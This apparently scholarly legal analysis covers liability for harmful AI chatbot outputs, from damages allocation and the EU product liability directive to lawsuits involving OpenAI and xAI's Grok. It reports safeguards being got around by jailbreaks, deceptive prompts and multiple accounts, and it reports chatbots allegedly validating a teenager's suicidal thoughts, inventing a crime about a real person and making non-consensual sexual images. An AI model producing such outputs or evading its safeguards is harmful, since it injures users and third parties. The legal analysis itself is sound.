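| Joint and several liability, if the neighbour collects from the developer | $500,000, less any contribution it recovers | Its contribution to the developer | $0 |
| Proportionate liability | $100,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| Unpaid share spread over the remaining parties by fault | $333,333 | $166,667 | $0 |

In *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability*, Barker and Steele describe how far American states have moved from joint and several liability. By 2000, only fifteen kept it in pure form. By the time of their article, eight did, another eight used pure proportionate liability, and most had some mixture of the two. Some states, for example, impose joint and several liability only on defendants whose fault exceeds a set percentage.

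These differences may not matter to the neighbour. Barker and Steele report that all the American systems keep joint and several liability for a defendant who negligently failed to protect the claimant against the specific risk of someone else's intentional wrong. If a court decides that a developer had such a duty and breached it, the developer could owe the full $500,000 despite bearing only 20% of the fault. The parties would then argue about whether the duty existed.

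Defenders of proportionate liability object that joint liability makes defendants pay for more than their share of responsibility and encourages claimants to pursue whoever is richest. An AI developer with a small part in a crime could plausibly be targeted this way. But Barker and Steele find no good general argument for replacing joint liability with proportionate liability. They also reject the idea that proportionate liability follows from comparative fault. Reducing an award because the claimant was careless is different from making an innocent claimant absorb a bankrupt wrongdoer's share.

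If the man had burned himself instead, his own fault would count against his claim. If he were 70% at fault, he would recover 30% of his loss in some states and nothing in states that bar claimants who were mostly to blame.

### One bad bottle or a risk in every copy

A rare random output is harder to classify. Suppose another customer asks how to clear a blocked drain and the chatbot recommends a dangerous mixture of chemicals, which it does once in a million such conversations.

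American law distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like one cracked bottle in a batch, and the manufacturer is liable no matter how careful it was. A design defect is present in every copy, and the claimant generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

If the product is the reply, the customer has a fair case for calling it a manufacturing defect. The developer intended a safe answer, almost everyone else received one, and the customer could no more have prevented the bad one than a shopper could prevent a cracked bottle. But if the product is the model, nothing went wrong with this copy, which had the same weights as every other copy and the same probability of giving the dangerous answer.

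There is a case for treating a one-in-a-million harmful output as a design defect, because the developer chose the training, sampling settings and filters that together produced that rate. The objection is that the customer will get nothing if the design is reasonable.

Whether a court treats a harmful output as a design defect or a manufacturing defect can decide the case. Suppose a service produces 12,000 harmful outputs a week and 1% of them injure someone, at an average loss of $50,000. That is 120 injuries and $6 million in losses a week. A better filter would prevent 90% of the loss, or $5.4 million. If the filter costs less than that per week, counting the harmless requests it would block, leaving it out looks unreasonable and the victims should win a design defect claim. If it costs $7 million a week, they should lose that claim, but they would win a manufacturing defect claim in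 either case.

Harmful outputs generally fit the category of design defect better than that of manufacturing defect. One exception is a server that ran an outdated filter or the wrong temperature setting, because it departed from its design. A less clear exception is the training run. Chang and colleagues found that models trained with the same recipe differ in how often they fail, so a lawyer could argue that the recipe is the design and an unusually weak model is a faulty product made from it. Every user of that model would then have the faulty product.

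### Damages in proportion to probability

The but-for test makes liability all or nothing. A developer pays nothing if there is a 38% chance that a fire would not have happened without its failure, but pays full damages if the chance is 51%. Over 1,000 similar fires, each with a 38% chance, the developer would owe nothing despite having caused about 380 of them.

Some courts avoid this in medical cases by compensating for a lost chance. If a careless delay reduces a patient's chance of survival from 40% to 25%, the patient would probably have died anyway, but a court may award 15% of the full damages. The same approach would give the neighbour in the fire case 38% of $500,000, or $190,000. Over many cases, the developer would pay for roughly the harm it caused. But no individual victim would receive the right amount, because each would get 38% whether or not their house would have burned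 anyway.

Stremitzer and Tabbach, in *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability*, defend making damages proportional to the probability that the defendant's negligence caused the harm. They show that this rule is less impaired than the alternatives when defendants may be insolvent or courts make mistakes, such as those caused by hindsight bias. Hindsight bias is a real danger with jailbreaks because a prompt that has worked looks much more predictable than it did beforehand.

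Market-share liability deals with a different uncertainty, about who caused the harm. Oliphant discusses the classic case in which two hunters carelessly fire towards a bystander and nobody can tell whose bullet hit. Where there are many possible defendants, some American courts have divided the damages according to each defendant's share of sales. They developed this approach for DES, a drug that injured the daughters of women who took it in pregnancy. Often, decades had passed before anyone tried to identify the manufacturer. Wright and Puppe note that in New York a manufacturer could not escape liability even by proving that it had not supplied a particular claimant's mother, because exempting it would have upset the division by sales.

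The rule could apply if the arsonist had used one of several chatbots and deleted his records. But sales were a reasonable guide to risk for DES because every manufacturer made the same drug, whereas models differ greatly. Suppose one model has 80% of the market and gives such instructions once in a million conversations, while its rival has 20% and gives them 20 times in a million. Dividing the damages by sales would assign 80% to the first developer. Weighting sales by these rates would assign it only 0.8/(0.8 + 4), or 17%.

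### Kaiserman's partial liability

Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, argues that even when everyone knows what happened, a defendant should pay only in proportion to how much their wrongdoing contributed to the loss.

In his example, drunkenness and a rainstorm together cause a car crash. Suppose the drunkenness would have led to a crash with probability 0.9 without the rain, and the rain with probability 0.2 without the drunkenness. The shares are then:

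- drunkenness: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82
- rainstorm: 0.2 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.18

The article first printed the two equations the wrong way round, and Kaiserman later corrected them. On his principle, the driver should pay 82% of the loss, and the victim bears the other 18% because no one is liable for the rain.

The same calculation for the jailbreak uses the probabilities for the crafted prompt on the robust model (0.02) and the plain prompt on the weak model (0.001). It attributes 95% of the output to the prompt and 5% to the model. The Shapley value, calculated from the jailbreak's four probabilities, split the output almost equally between the two.

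The calculation ignores how likely the weak model is to produce the harmful output when given the crafted prompt. If that probability were 0.03 instead of 0.5, the weak model would be only slightly worse than the robust one under attack, yet its share would still be 5%. A developer could therefore make a model far easier to jailbreak without owing a larger fraction of any loss. It is also unclear whether the random draw should count as a cause, like the rain. If it does, the victim has to bear the draw's share of the loss too.

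Baron and colleagues object to the whole approach. In one of their examples, two directors bankrupt a company. One loses $1 million through mild carelessness common among directors, and the other loses $100,000 through gross negligence. A court that cares about negligence can hold the second director more liable for being more negligent, without asking who was "more of a cause". They add that different measures of causation serve different purposes. Kaiserman himself has written that no measure is better than the others independently of its applications. A measure based on necessity would rate the prompt and the weak model almost equally, at 0.998 and 0.96, so the choice of measure could determine how most of the damages are allocated.

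### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and imposes liability without fault. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use through the cloud. The developer counts as a manufacturer, and so does a retailer that puts its own name on a chatbot. If both are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand must therefore pay for injuries but not for money the agent loses.

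A developer's best argument may be that the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmful health advice did not make a printed newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that harmful instructions do not make a chatbot defective either. The claimant would answer that the software that generated the instructions is itself defective. The directive does not settle which view is right.

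A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The assessment includes foreseeable misuse, but the examples given are lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children, which are very different from jailbreaking a model to get help with arson. The neighbour could argue instead that weak resistance to a known attack resembles a cybersecurity vulnerability, which can make a product defective. Showing that a more robust model exists would not be enough, because the existence of a better product does not by itself prove that another is defective.

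Once the neighbour has proved a defect, the arsonist's crime doesn't reduce what the developer owes. The directive's example is a third party who exploits a security vulnerability. If the arsonist had burned himself, with the same prompt and the same defect, a court could reduce or refuse his compensation because of his own fault.

Claimants also get help with proof. A defendant must disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and if it does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works internally, and the defendant may rebut each presumption.

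The directive uses one test for manufacturing and design defects, so a court need not decide which kind of defect a rare output comes from. It gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of a malfunction so obvious that a court should presume a defect, and the drain-cleaning advice arguably qualifies too. A court may also find a product defective because another product from the same production series was defective. All copies of a model share the same weights, so one successful claim could make later ones much easier.

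A developer can escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This defence might cover a new kind of attack, but it is unlikely to cover a jailbreak that a program can find for $58. The developer of a hosted model can't argue that the defect appeared only after release if the defect came from software the developer still controls or from a missing safety update. It also can't use its terms of service to limit its liability to the neighbour.

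The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. A model released in November stays under the 1985 rules unless a later update modifies it substantially. Member states must have their own laws in place by the same date. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. Claimants generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so Austrians may have to rely on older law until parliament acts.

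### California and New York

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by Assembly Bill 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The section does not affect other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The developer could still blame the arsonist in the fire case, but it could not defend the drain-cleaning advice simply by saying that the model acted by itself. Arguing that the sampler happened to pick that answer sounds much like blaming the AI, but the low rate could still be relevant to what the developer could foresee. The section does not create strict liability, so the claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground.

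New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act once addressed malicious users directly. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 concerned disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It attributed harm by an "intervening human actor" to the developer only under three conditions:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
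- The person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities.
- The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through design, security or safety measures.

This clause may not be law now. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that overhauls the original and closely follows California's law on frontier models. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Either way, the neighbour could not sue under the act, because it is enforced by the attorney general and gives private individuals no right of action, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher.

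### Strict liability or negligence

Scholars disagree about whether AI developers should pay for harm they took reasonable care to avoid. In the drain-cleaning example, a developer has no financial reason to install a filter that costs $7 million and saves $5.4 million, whether the rule is negligence or strict liability. Without the filter, the 120 weekly victims bear their own losses under negligence, while under strict liability the developer pays them $6 million.

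Liability rules affect how widely a developer offers its service. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a careful defendant under a negligence rule has no reason to limit a risky activity, because it pays nothing for the harm that remains. Under strict liability, it has to count that harm as a cost. Gabriel Weil applied similar reasoning to AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He also proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk too large for anyone to insure, since a developer can't pay damages after a catastrophe.

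Bryan Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) favours negligence because it focuses on the conduct of the people who build AI. Strict liability for every jailbreak would also make developers insure the public against crimes by their users. Developers might respond by refusing many harmless requests, and the people refused would have no claim against anyone.

The argument for strict liability is stronger for the drain-cleaning advice than for the arson. The customer who received the advice did nothing wrong and had no way to reduce the risk, whereas the developer could measure it and spread the cost over all its users. The user's choice matters more in the arson case, and a court applying negligence rules can consider how hard the arsonist had to work to get past the safeguards.

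In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it later withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. By October 2026, lawmakers had split over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

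### The evidence each rule calls for

Most of the evidence about a harmful output is in the hands of the companies that a claimant would sue.

| Question for the court | Useful evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Would better safeguards have prevented the output? | Success rates for the same prompt with and without them | Developer |
| Could the user have found the content elsewhere? | Search results and replies from other models | Anyone can check |
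| Was the misuse foreseeable? | Known jailbreaks and internal test results, with dates | The public and the developer |
| How much was the user at fault? | The whole conversation, the number of attempts and any warnings | Deployer or developer |
| Did the system depart from its design? | Model version, settings and filter status for that request | Operator of the server |
| How large is a proportional award? | Measured rates with exact counts and margins of error | Developer |

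Ten thousand attempts to get a harmful output can be evidence against the user who made them and also against a deployer that failed to notice them. If a developer has measured how often its model produces such outputs, the measurement can both help and hurt its case, because it shows that the company tested the model and that it knew about the risk when it released it.

A developer might therefore be tempted not to measure. The EU's disclosure rules only partly remove that temptation, because they cover evidence the defendant already has, including documents it can compile from existing records, but do not clearly require it to run a new experiment. An independent expert could run one, but would need access to the model, filters and settings in use when the output was produced, and the developer may since have replaced all three.

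## Court disputes over who caused an output

Companies sued over a harmful output often argue that the user's prompting produced it. By December 2026, courts in Munich and Amsterdam had heard that argument and ruled against the company. A Georgia court had ruled for OpenAI in a case where the user had seen warnings. In other cases, including the lawsuits over deaths, the argument appears only in the parties' filings, whose allegations no court has yet confirmed.

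Several of these cases concern reproduced articles, song lyrics or a false accusation rather than dangerous instructions. They still raise the question of who caused the output, because in each case the company says it did not want its model to produce it.

### The New York Times and "tens of thousands of attempts"

In December 2023, The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in a New York federal court for training language models on its articles. Exhibit J to the complaint gave 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from the paper almost word for word.

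OpenAI challenged the exhibit in a motion to dismiss in February 2024. *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024) quotes the motion's opening, which alleged that the Times had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products. OpenAI said the person needed "tens of thousands of attempts" and succeeded only by using deceptive prompts to exploit a bug, which the company had committed to addressing. The Times replied that prompting with the first few words or sentences of an article was enough to produce the memorised text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). The newspaper accused OpenAI of treating the detection of copying as wrongdoing.

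Both accounts could be true, since a simple prompt may work only rarely. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the exhibit contains no more than one example for every 200 attempts. That ratio is a poor guide to how often any particular prompt works, because the attempts may have covered many articles and the Times may have left out some successes.

The number of attempts helps to show whether ordinary readers would use ChatGPT to get Times articles for free, since few people would try 200 times, but it has little bearing on whether the model had memorised the articles. Even if a model that had never seen an article could guess each next word correctly half the time, it would reproduce 100 words in a row only about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so tens of thousands of attempts can't explain a long exact match. The opening words in the prompt can't explain it either if the reply continues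 well beyond them.

In April 2025, the judge let the main copyright claims go forward. At that stage a court assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the judge did not rule on OpenAI's account of how the Times got its examples.

### GEMA and simple prompts

GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Neither side disputed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on the lyrics. According to DW, OpenAI argued that its models stored no specific texts, and that users were responsible for the outputs because ChatGPT produced them only in response to prompts.

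The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments on 11 November 2025. It treated the lyrics in the model and the lyrics in the replies as separate infringements.

Munich Regional Court I had to decide whether training had fixed lyrics in the model's parameters. According to the editorial headnotes to its decision, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish this by comparing the original lyrics with the model's reply to a simple prompt. Memorised lyrics count as a copy under German law even though no one can identify a file that contains them. For this question, the prompt was a test of the model, so it made no difference who sent it.

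The user's role mattered more for the replies. The court reasoned that whoever controls the act of copying is liable for it, and accepted that an operator can lose this control to a user who "provokes" an output. It held that an operator does not lose control through simple prompts, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary. The court's press release, which Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reproduces in English, explains that OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and was responsible for their architecture, and that the models determined the specific content of the replies.

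Under this reasoning, a German court that believed OpenAI's account of deceptive prompts in the New York case might find that the user had provoked the output of the articles. But the finding about memorisation would still stand, because a copy inside the model exists whether or not anyone extracts it.

The meaning of "provoked" is also unsettled. A user could provoke an output with one crafted prompt, or by sending a plain request thousands of times until it succeeds. Since GEMA's prompts were simple, the court did not have to decide whether persistence alone can shift control to the user. A rule based only on a prompt's wording would treat someone who repeats a plain request 10,000 times as an ordinary user, although that person may be trying much harder to get the output than someone who pastes in a jailbreak.

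The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and in their replies, with a fine of up to €250,000 for violations. The ruling isn't final. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case tracker from the law firm Hogan Lovells, listed the dispute as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court in May 2026.

The same regional court ruled against the AI music generator Suno in another GEMA case. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) bars Suno from reproducing or publicly performing altered versions of five musical works and the refrain of a sixth without GEMA's consent.

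### Walters and the user who had seen warnings

In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from the foundation (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In his *Plaintiff’s Brief in Opposition to Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, he said that OpenAI had published false statements describing him as the defendant in a lawsuit that did not exist.

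Riehl had not asked for an accusation or mentioned Walters to get one. His repeated requests may have made an invented answer more likely than a single request would have, but he was trying to get an accurate summary. This makes the case very different from a jailbreak, in which the user wants the harmful output.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, for three independent reasons. The first, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains, was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the reply as a statement of fact. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users that ChatGPT can be inaccurate, and the reply contained warnings, contradictions and other signs that it was unreliable. The second, as the ABA Journal reported, was that OpenAI had neither been negligent nor acted with actual malice. Actual malice means publishing a statement while knowing that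 it is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. Public figures who sue for defamation in the United States have to prove it, which is why OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) begins its account of the facts with Walters's national fame. The third reason was that Walters could not recover any damages.

None of these reasons depended on Riehl having caused the false statement. His knowledge mattered because defamation depends on how a reader understands the words. If he had forwarded the reply, without the warnings, to someone who knew nothing about ChatGPT, the first reason for dismissing the claim would have been much weaker, even though the model's part in producing the reply would have been the same.

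The warnings also show that OpenAI knew its model sometimes invents facts. The judge evidently did not think this general knowledge made the company negligent. A company that knew its model kept inventing crimes about one particular person would have a weaker defense, because it could have addressed that specific error.

### Raine and the misuse defence

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him harmful information instead of raising the alarm.

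In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied responsibility for a teenager's suicide. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes its claim that his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI added that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

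The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing. In a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025), he objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI is making two separate arguments. Its claim about Adam's history concerns whether he would have died without ChatGPT, while its claim about misuse concerns why ChatGPT produced the replies. Either claim could be right while the other is wrong. For example, a teenager could already have been at serious risk and still have received harmful replies without trying to get past a safeguard.

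The terms of use don't help much with the second argument, because they show what a user agreed to rather than how likely the model was to give a harmful reply. The people most likely to break a prohibition on discussing self-harm are those the safeguards are meant to protect, so OpenAI will have difficulty calling such conversations unforeseeable.

The 100 referrals to help can support either side. They suggest that the safeguards often worked, but calculating a failure rate would require the number of harmful replies and the total number of messages about suicide. The referrals may also show that the system had detected signs of a crisis many times, so the family could argue that the service should have done more than repeat the same advice.

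The misuse defence was still unresolved in December 2026. That month, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reported 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. In one, Charbel Habib blames ChatGPT for the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. If his account is accurate, the harm came from a theme that built up over long conversations, so a court may have no single prompt or reply to examine.

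Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are better evidence of a coordinated campaign than of eight investigations independently reaching the same conclusion.

OpenAI has used a different defence in a case where a user harmed other people. A woman suing the company alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Unlike the defence in Raine, which depends on how Adam used the product, this one depends on what the gunman's conversations revealed about his plans.

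### Grok and the argument that the user holds the tool

On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of the social network X could edit other people's photographs with Grok, a chatbot made by his company xAI. Many used it to make images that undressed people without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. It estimated that about 23,000 of these images appeared to show children.

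PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) describes a post in which Musk warned that users who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The companies also limited image generation to paying users on 9 January and added further restrictions later that month.

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, considered these measures inadequate and asked an Amsterdam court for an urgent ban. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of the testing on each side:

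1. On 6 March, the companies' lawyers categorically denied that Grok could produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
2. On 9 March, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him undressing. Grok made the video without checking whether he had agreed.
3. The companies then tried Offlimits' prompts themselves and reported that the version of Grok built into X refused them.
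4. They had not tested prompts that gave an age under 18, because such prompts are illegal.

The judge held that the refusals did not remove the doubts about the safeguards. The companies had claimed that the request could not work at all, so a single video was enough to cast doubt on their claim, and the judge did not need to determine how often the request worked. The companies had also undermined their claim by arguing that nobody could guarantee complete compliance.

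The companies also argued that the user makes the images and merely "uses Grok as a tool". The judge replied that this could not prevent a ban, whether or not the companies were also liable for the images. xAI controlled what Grok could do, so it was the right party to stop the images. The judge banned xAI from generating them and X from offering Grok while the violations continued, with penalties for each company of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

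The judge could leave open who had caused the images because Offlimits wanted to prevent new ones and had not asked for damages. A claim for compensation would be harder to decide without settling that question. The man in the video could reasonably seek payment from both the person who typed the request and the company that fulfilled it, and a court would then have to consider what each had done.

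### xAI's lawsuits against its own users

In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man who was already facing criminal charges. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was apparently the first time an AI company had sued a user over its own system's output. xAI alleges that he opened multiple accounts and used "misleading prompts" to get around Grok's safeguards and make sexual images of adults and children, KRDO reported. The company wants damages for breach of its terms of service. In August, it sued an Arkansas photographer over images allegedly made from pictures of his young clients (gen-ai.news, *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok*, 2026).

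If xAI proves its allegations, the users will have broken their contracts with the company and may have committed serious crimes. That would not settle what xAI owes the people in the pictures, who never signed those contracts. Proving that misleading prompts defeated the safeguards would also show that the safeguards could be defeated, which other claimants could use against the company.

Three Tennessee teenagers brought a class action over sexual images of them as minors, and two more plaintiffs joined in July, according to Michigan Public (2026). The plaintiffs allege that Grok's maker, by then renamed SpaceXAI, also failed to give the authorities enough information about a suspected perpetrator. In a separate proposed class action by women whose images Grok had altered, a California federal judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get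 Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both states allege the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and that Oregon also alleges it was unlawful to offer Grok with such weak safeguards. Another allegation appears in the headline of Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). If a mode was built to produce nudity, users did not have to bypass safeguards to get nudity from it, and the dispute would be about why the mode did not exclude real people and children.

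xAI has also challenged a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. It complained that the law has no exemption for companies that try in good faith to stop users from making such images, and that each violation can cost $500,000, as Fortune (2026) reported. A federal judge refused in September to suspend the law. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) explains that he ruled only that xAI had not shown immediate, irreparable harm. xAI had waited until five days before the law took effect to sue, and in a passage quoted by the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), the judge took the delay as a sign that the company did not really fear such harm. The ruling therefore gives no guidance on whether good-faith safeguards should protect a company from its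 users' conduct.

Regulators have looked at the service as a whole. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), by the British media regulator Ofcom, concerns whether X assessed the risk of illegal content and took proportionate measures against it. Ofcom can decide this without tracing any particular image to a prompt. In October 2026, it narrowed the investigation to illegal content and had reached no findings. The European Commission opened its own investigation in January 2026 into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. Because there are millions of images, it matters little to either regulator whether one user got an image through repeated prompting or by chance.

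### How the cases compare

The table sets out the facts that might affect how much a company can blame the prompting.

| Case | How the user asked | Attempts | Who suffered the harm | What the company knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | With the opening words of articles; deceptively, according to OpenAI | Tens of thousands, according to OpenAI | The newspaper, which had arranged the tests | By February 2024, OpenAI was calling the cause a bug |
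| GEMA | Simple requests | Persistence was not needed | Songwriters and publishers | It had trained the model on the lyrics |
| Walters | For an accurate summary of a lawsuit | Several failed first | A third party | ChatGPT sometimes invents facts |
| Raine | In messages about suicide | No single request | The user | The chatbot had referred him to help over 100 times, according to OpenAI |
| Offlimits | Directly, for a video of a man undressing | One successful prompt in evidence | The man in the photograph | Public outcry in January and a warning letter in February |
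| xAI's first suit against a user | With misleading prompts, according to xAI | Through multiple accounts, according to xAI | The people depicted | Its safeguards were in place, according to xAI |

The directness of the prompt is the only one of these facts that a court has used to decide whether the company or the user was responsible for an output. The Munich court relied on the simplicity of the prompts. The Amsterdam judge also considered a direct request, but only as evidence that the safeguards did not work.

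No court based its ruling on the number of attempts. OpenAI's count in the New York case and xAI's allegation about multiple accounts are untested, and each company benefits from its own claim. In the Georgia case, Riehl's failed attempts were part of the background, but the judge relied on the warnings Riehl had seen.

The companies' knowledge counted against them in Amsterdam, where the judge imposed penalties partly because they had kept denying a problem despite the evidence. Walters's evidence of OpenAI's knowledge did not help him, because it showed only that the company knew of errors in general. The victim's identity has so far mattered mainly in the parties' arguments. OpenAI can accuse Adam Raine of misusing ChatGPT because he was its user, but no equivalent defence is available against GEMA or the man in the photograph, who had not asked the model for anything.

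The two courts that ruled against companies relied most on who controlled the system, which the table leaves out. Control is easier to establish than a share of causation. A judge doesn't have to decide how much of an output came from the prompt to see that OpenAI trained the model and that xAI can change Grok's filters.

### Chance in the courtroom

None of these rulings depended on the randomness of sampling. The Munich court came closest when it considered whether ChatGPT could have produced the lyrics by coincidence, which it found implausible given their length and complexity. But the court was asking whether a model could write the same words as a songwriter without having memorised them, not whether sampling might have produced a different reply to the same prompt.

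The court's method partly guards against sampling chance. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that a claimant can prove memorisation by showing that a model repeatedly gives the same or a very similar answer to simple prompts, with web search turned off. Repetition shows that the answer is typical of the model, but it isn't strictly necessary for proving memorisation, because a model that recited a whole song once in 1,000 attempts would still have to contain the song.

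Randomness could have mattered more in the Amsterdam case, where Grok made the video for Offlimits but refused the companies' later requests. The difference may have come from random sampling, from the companies testing a different version of Grok, or from xAI changing a filter in the meantime. The court did not decide which explanation was correct.

If each side had tried once under identical conditions, one success and one refusal would be compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. A refusal is also what the companies should expect from a safeguard that usually works. The companies would need about 59 refusals in a row to rule out a success rate of 5% with 95% confidence.

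After the meeting on 9 March, the companies' lawyers asked Offlimits for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. They did not ask how many times Offlimits had tried, which they would have needed to know to estimate how often the safeguard failed. Offlimits could have told them, but only the companies could have known which filters were running and whether the random draws had been saved.
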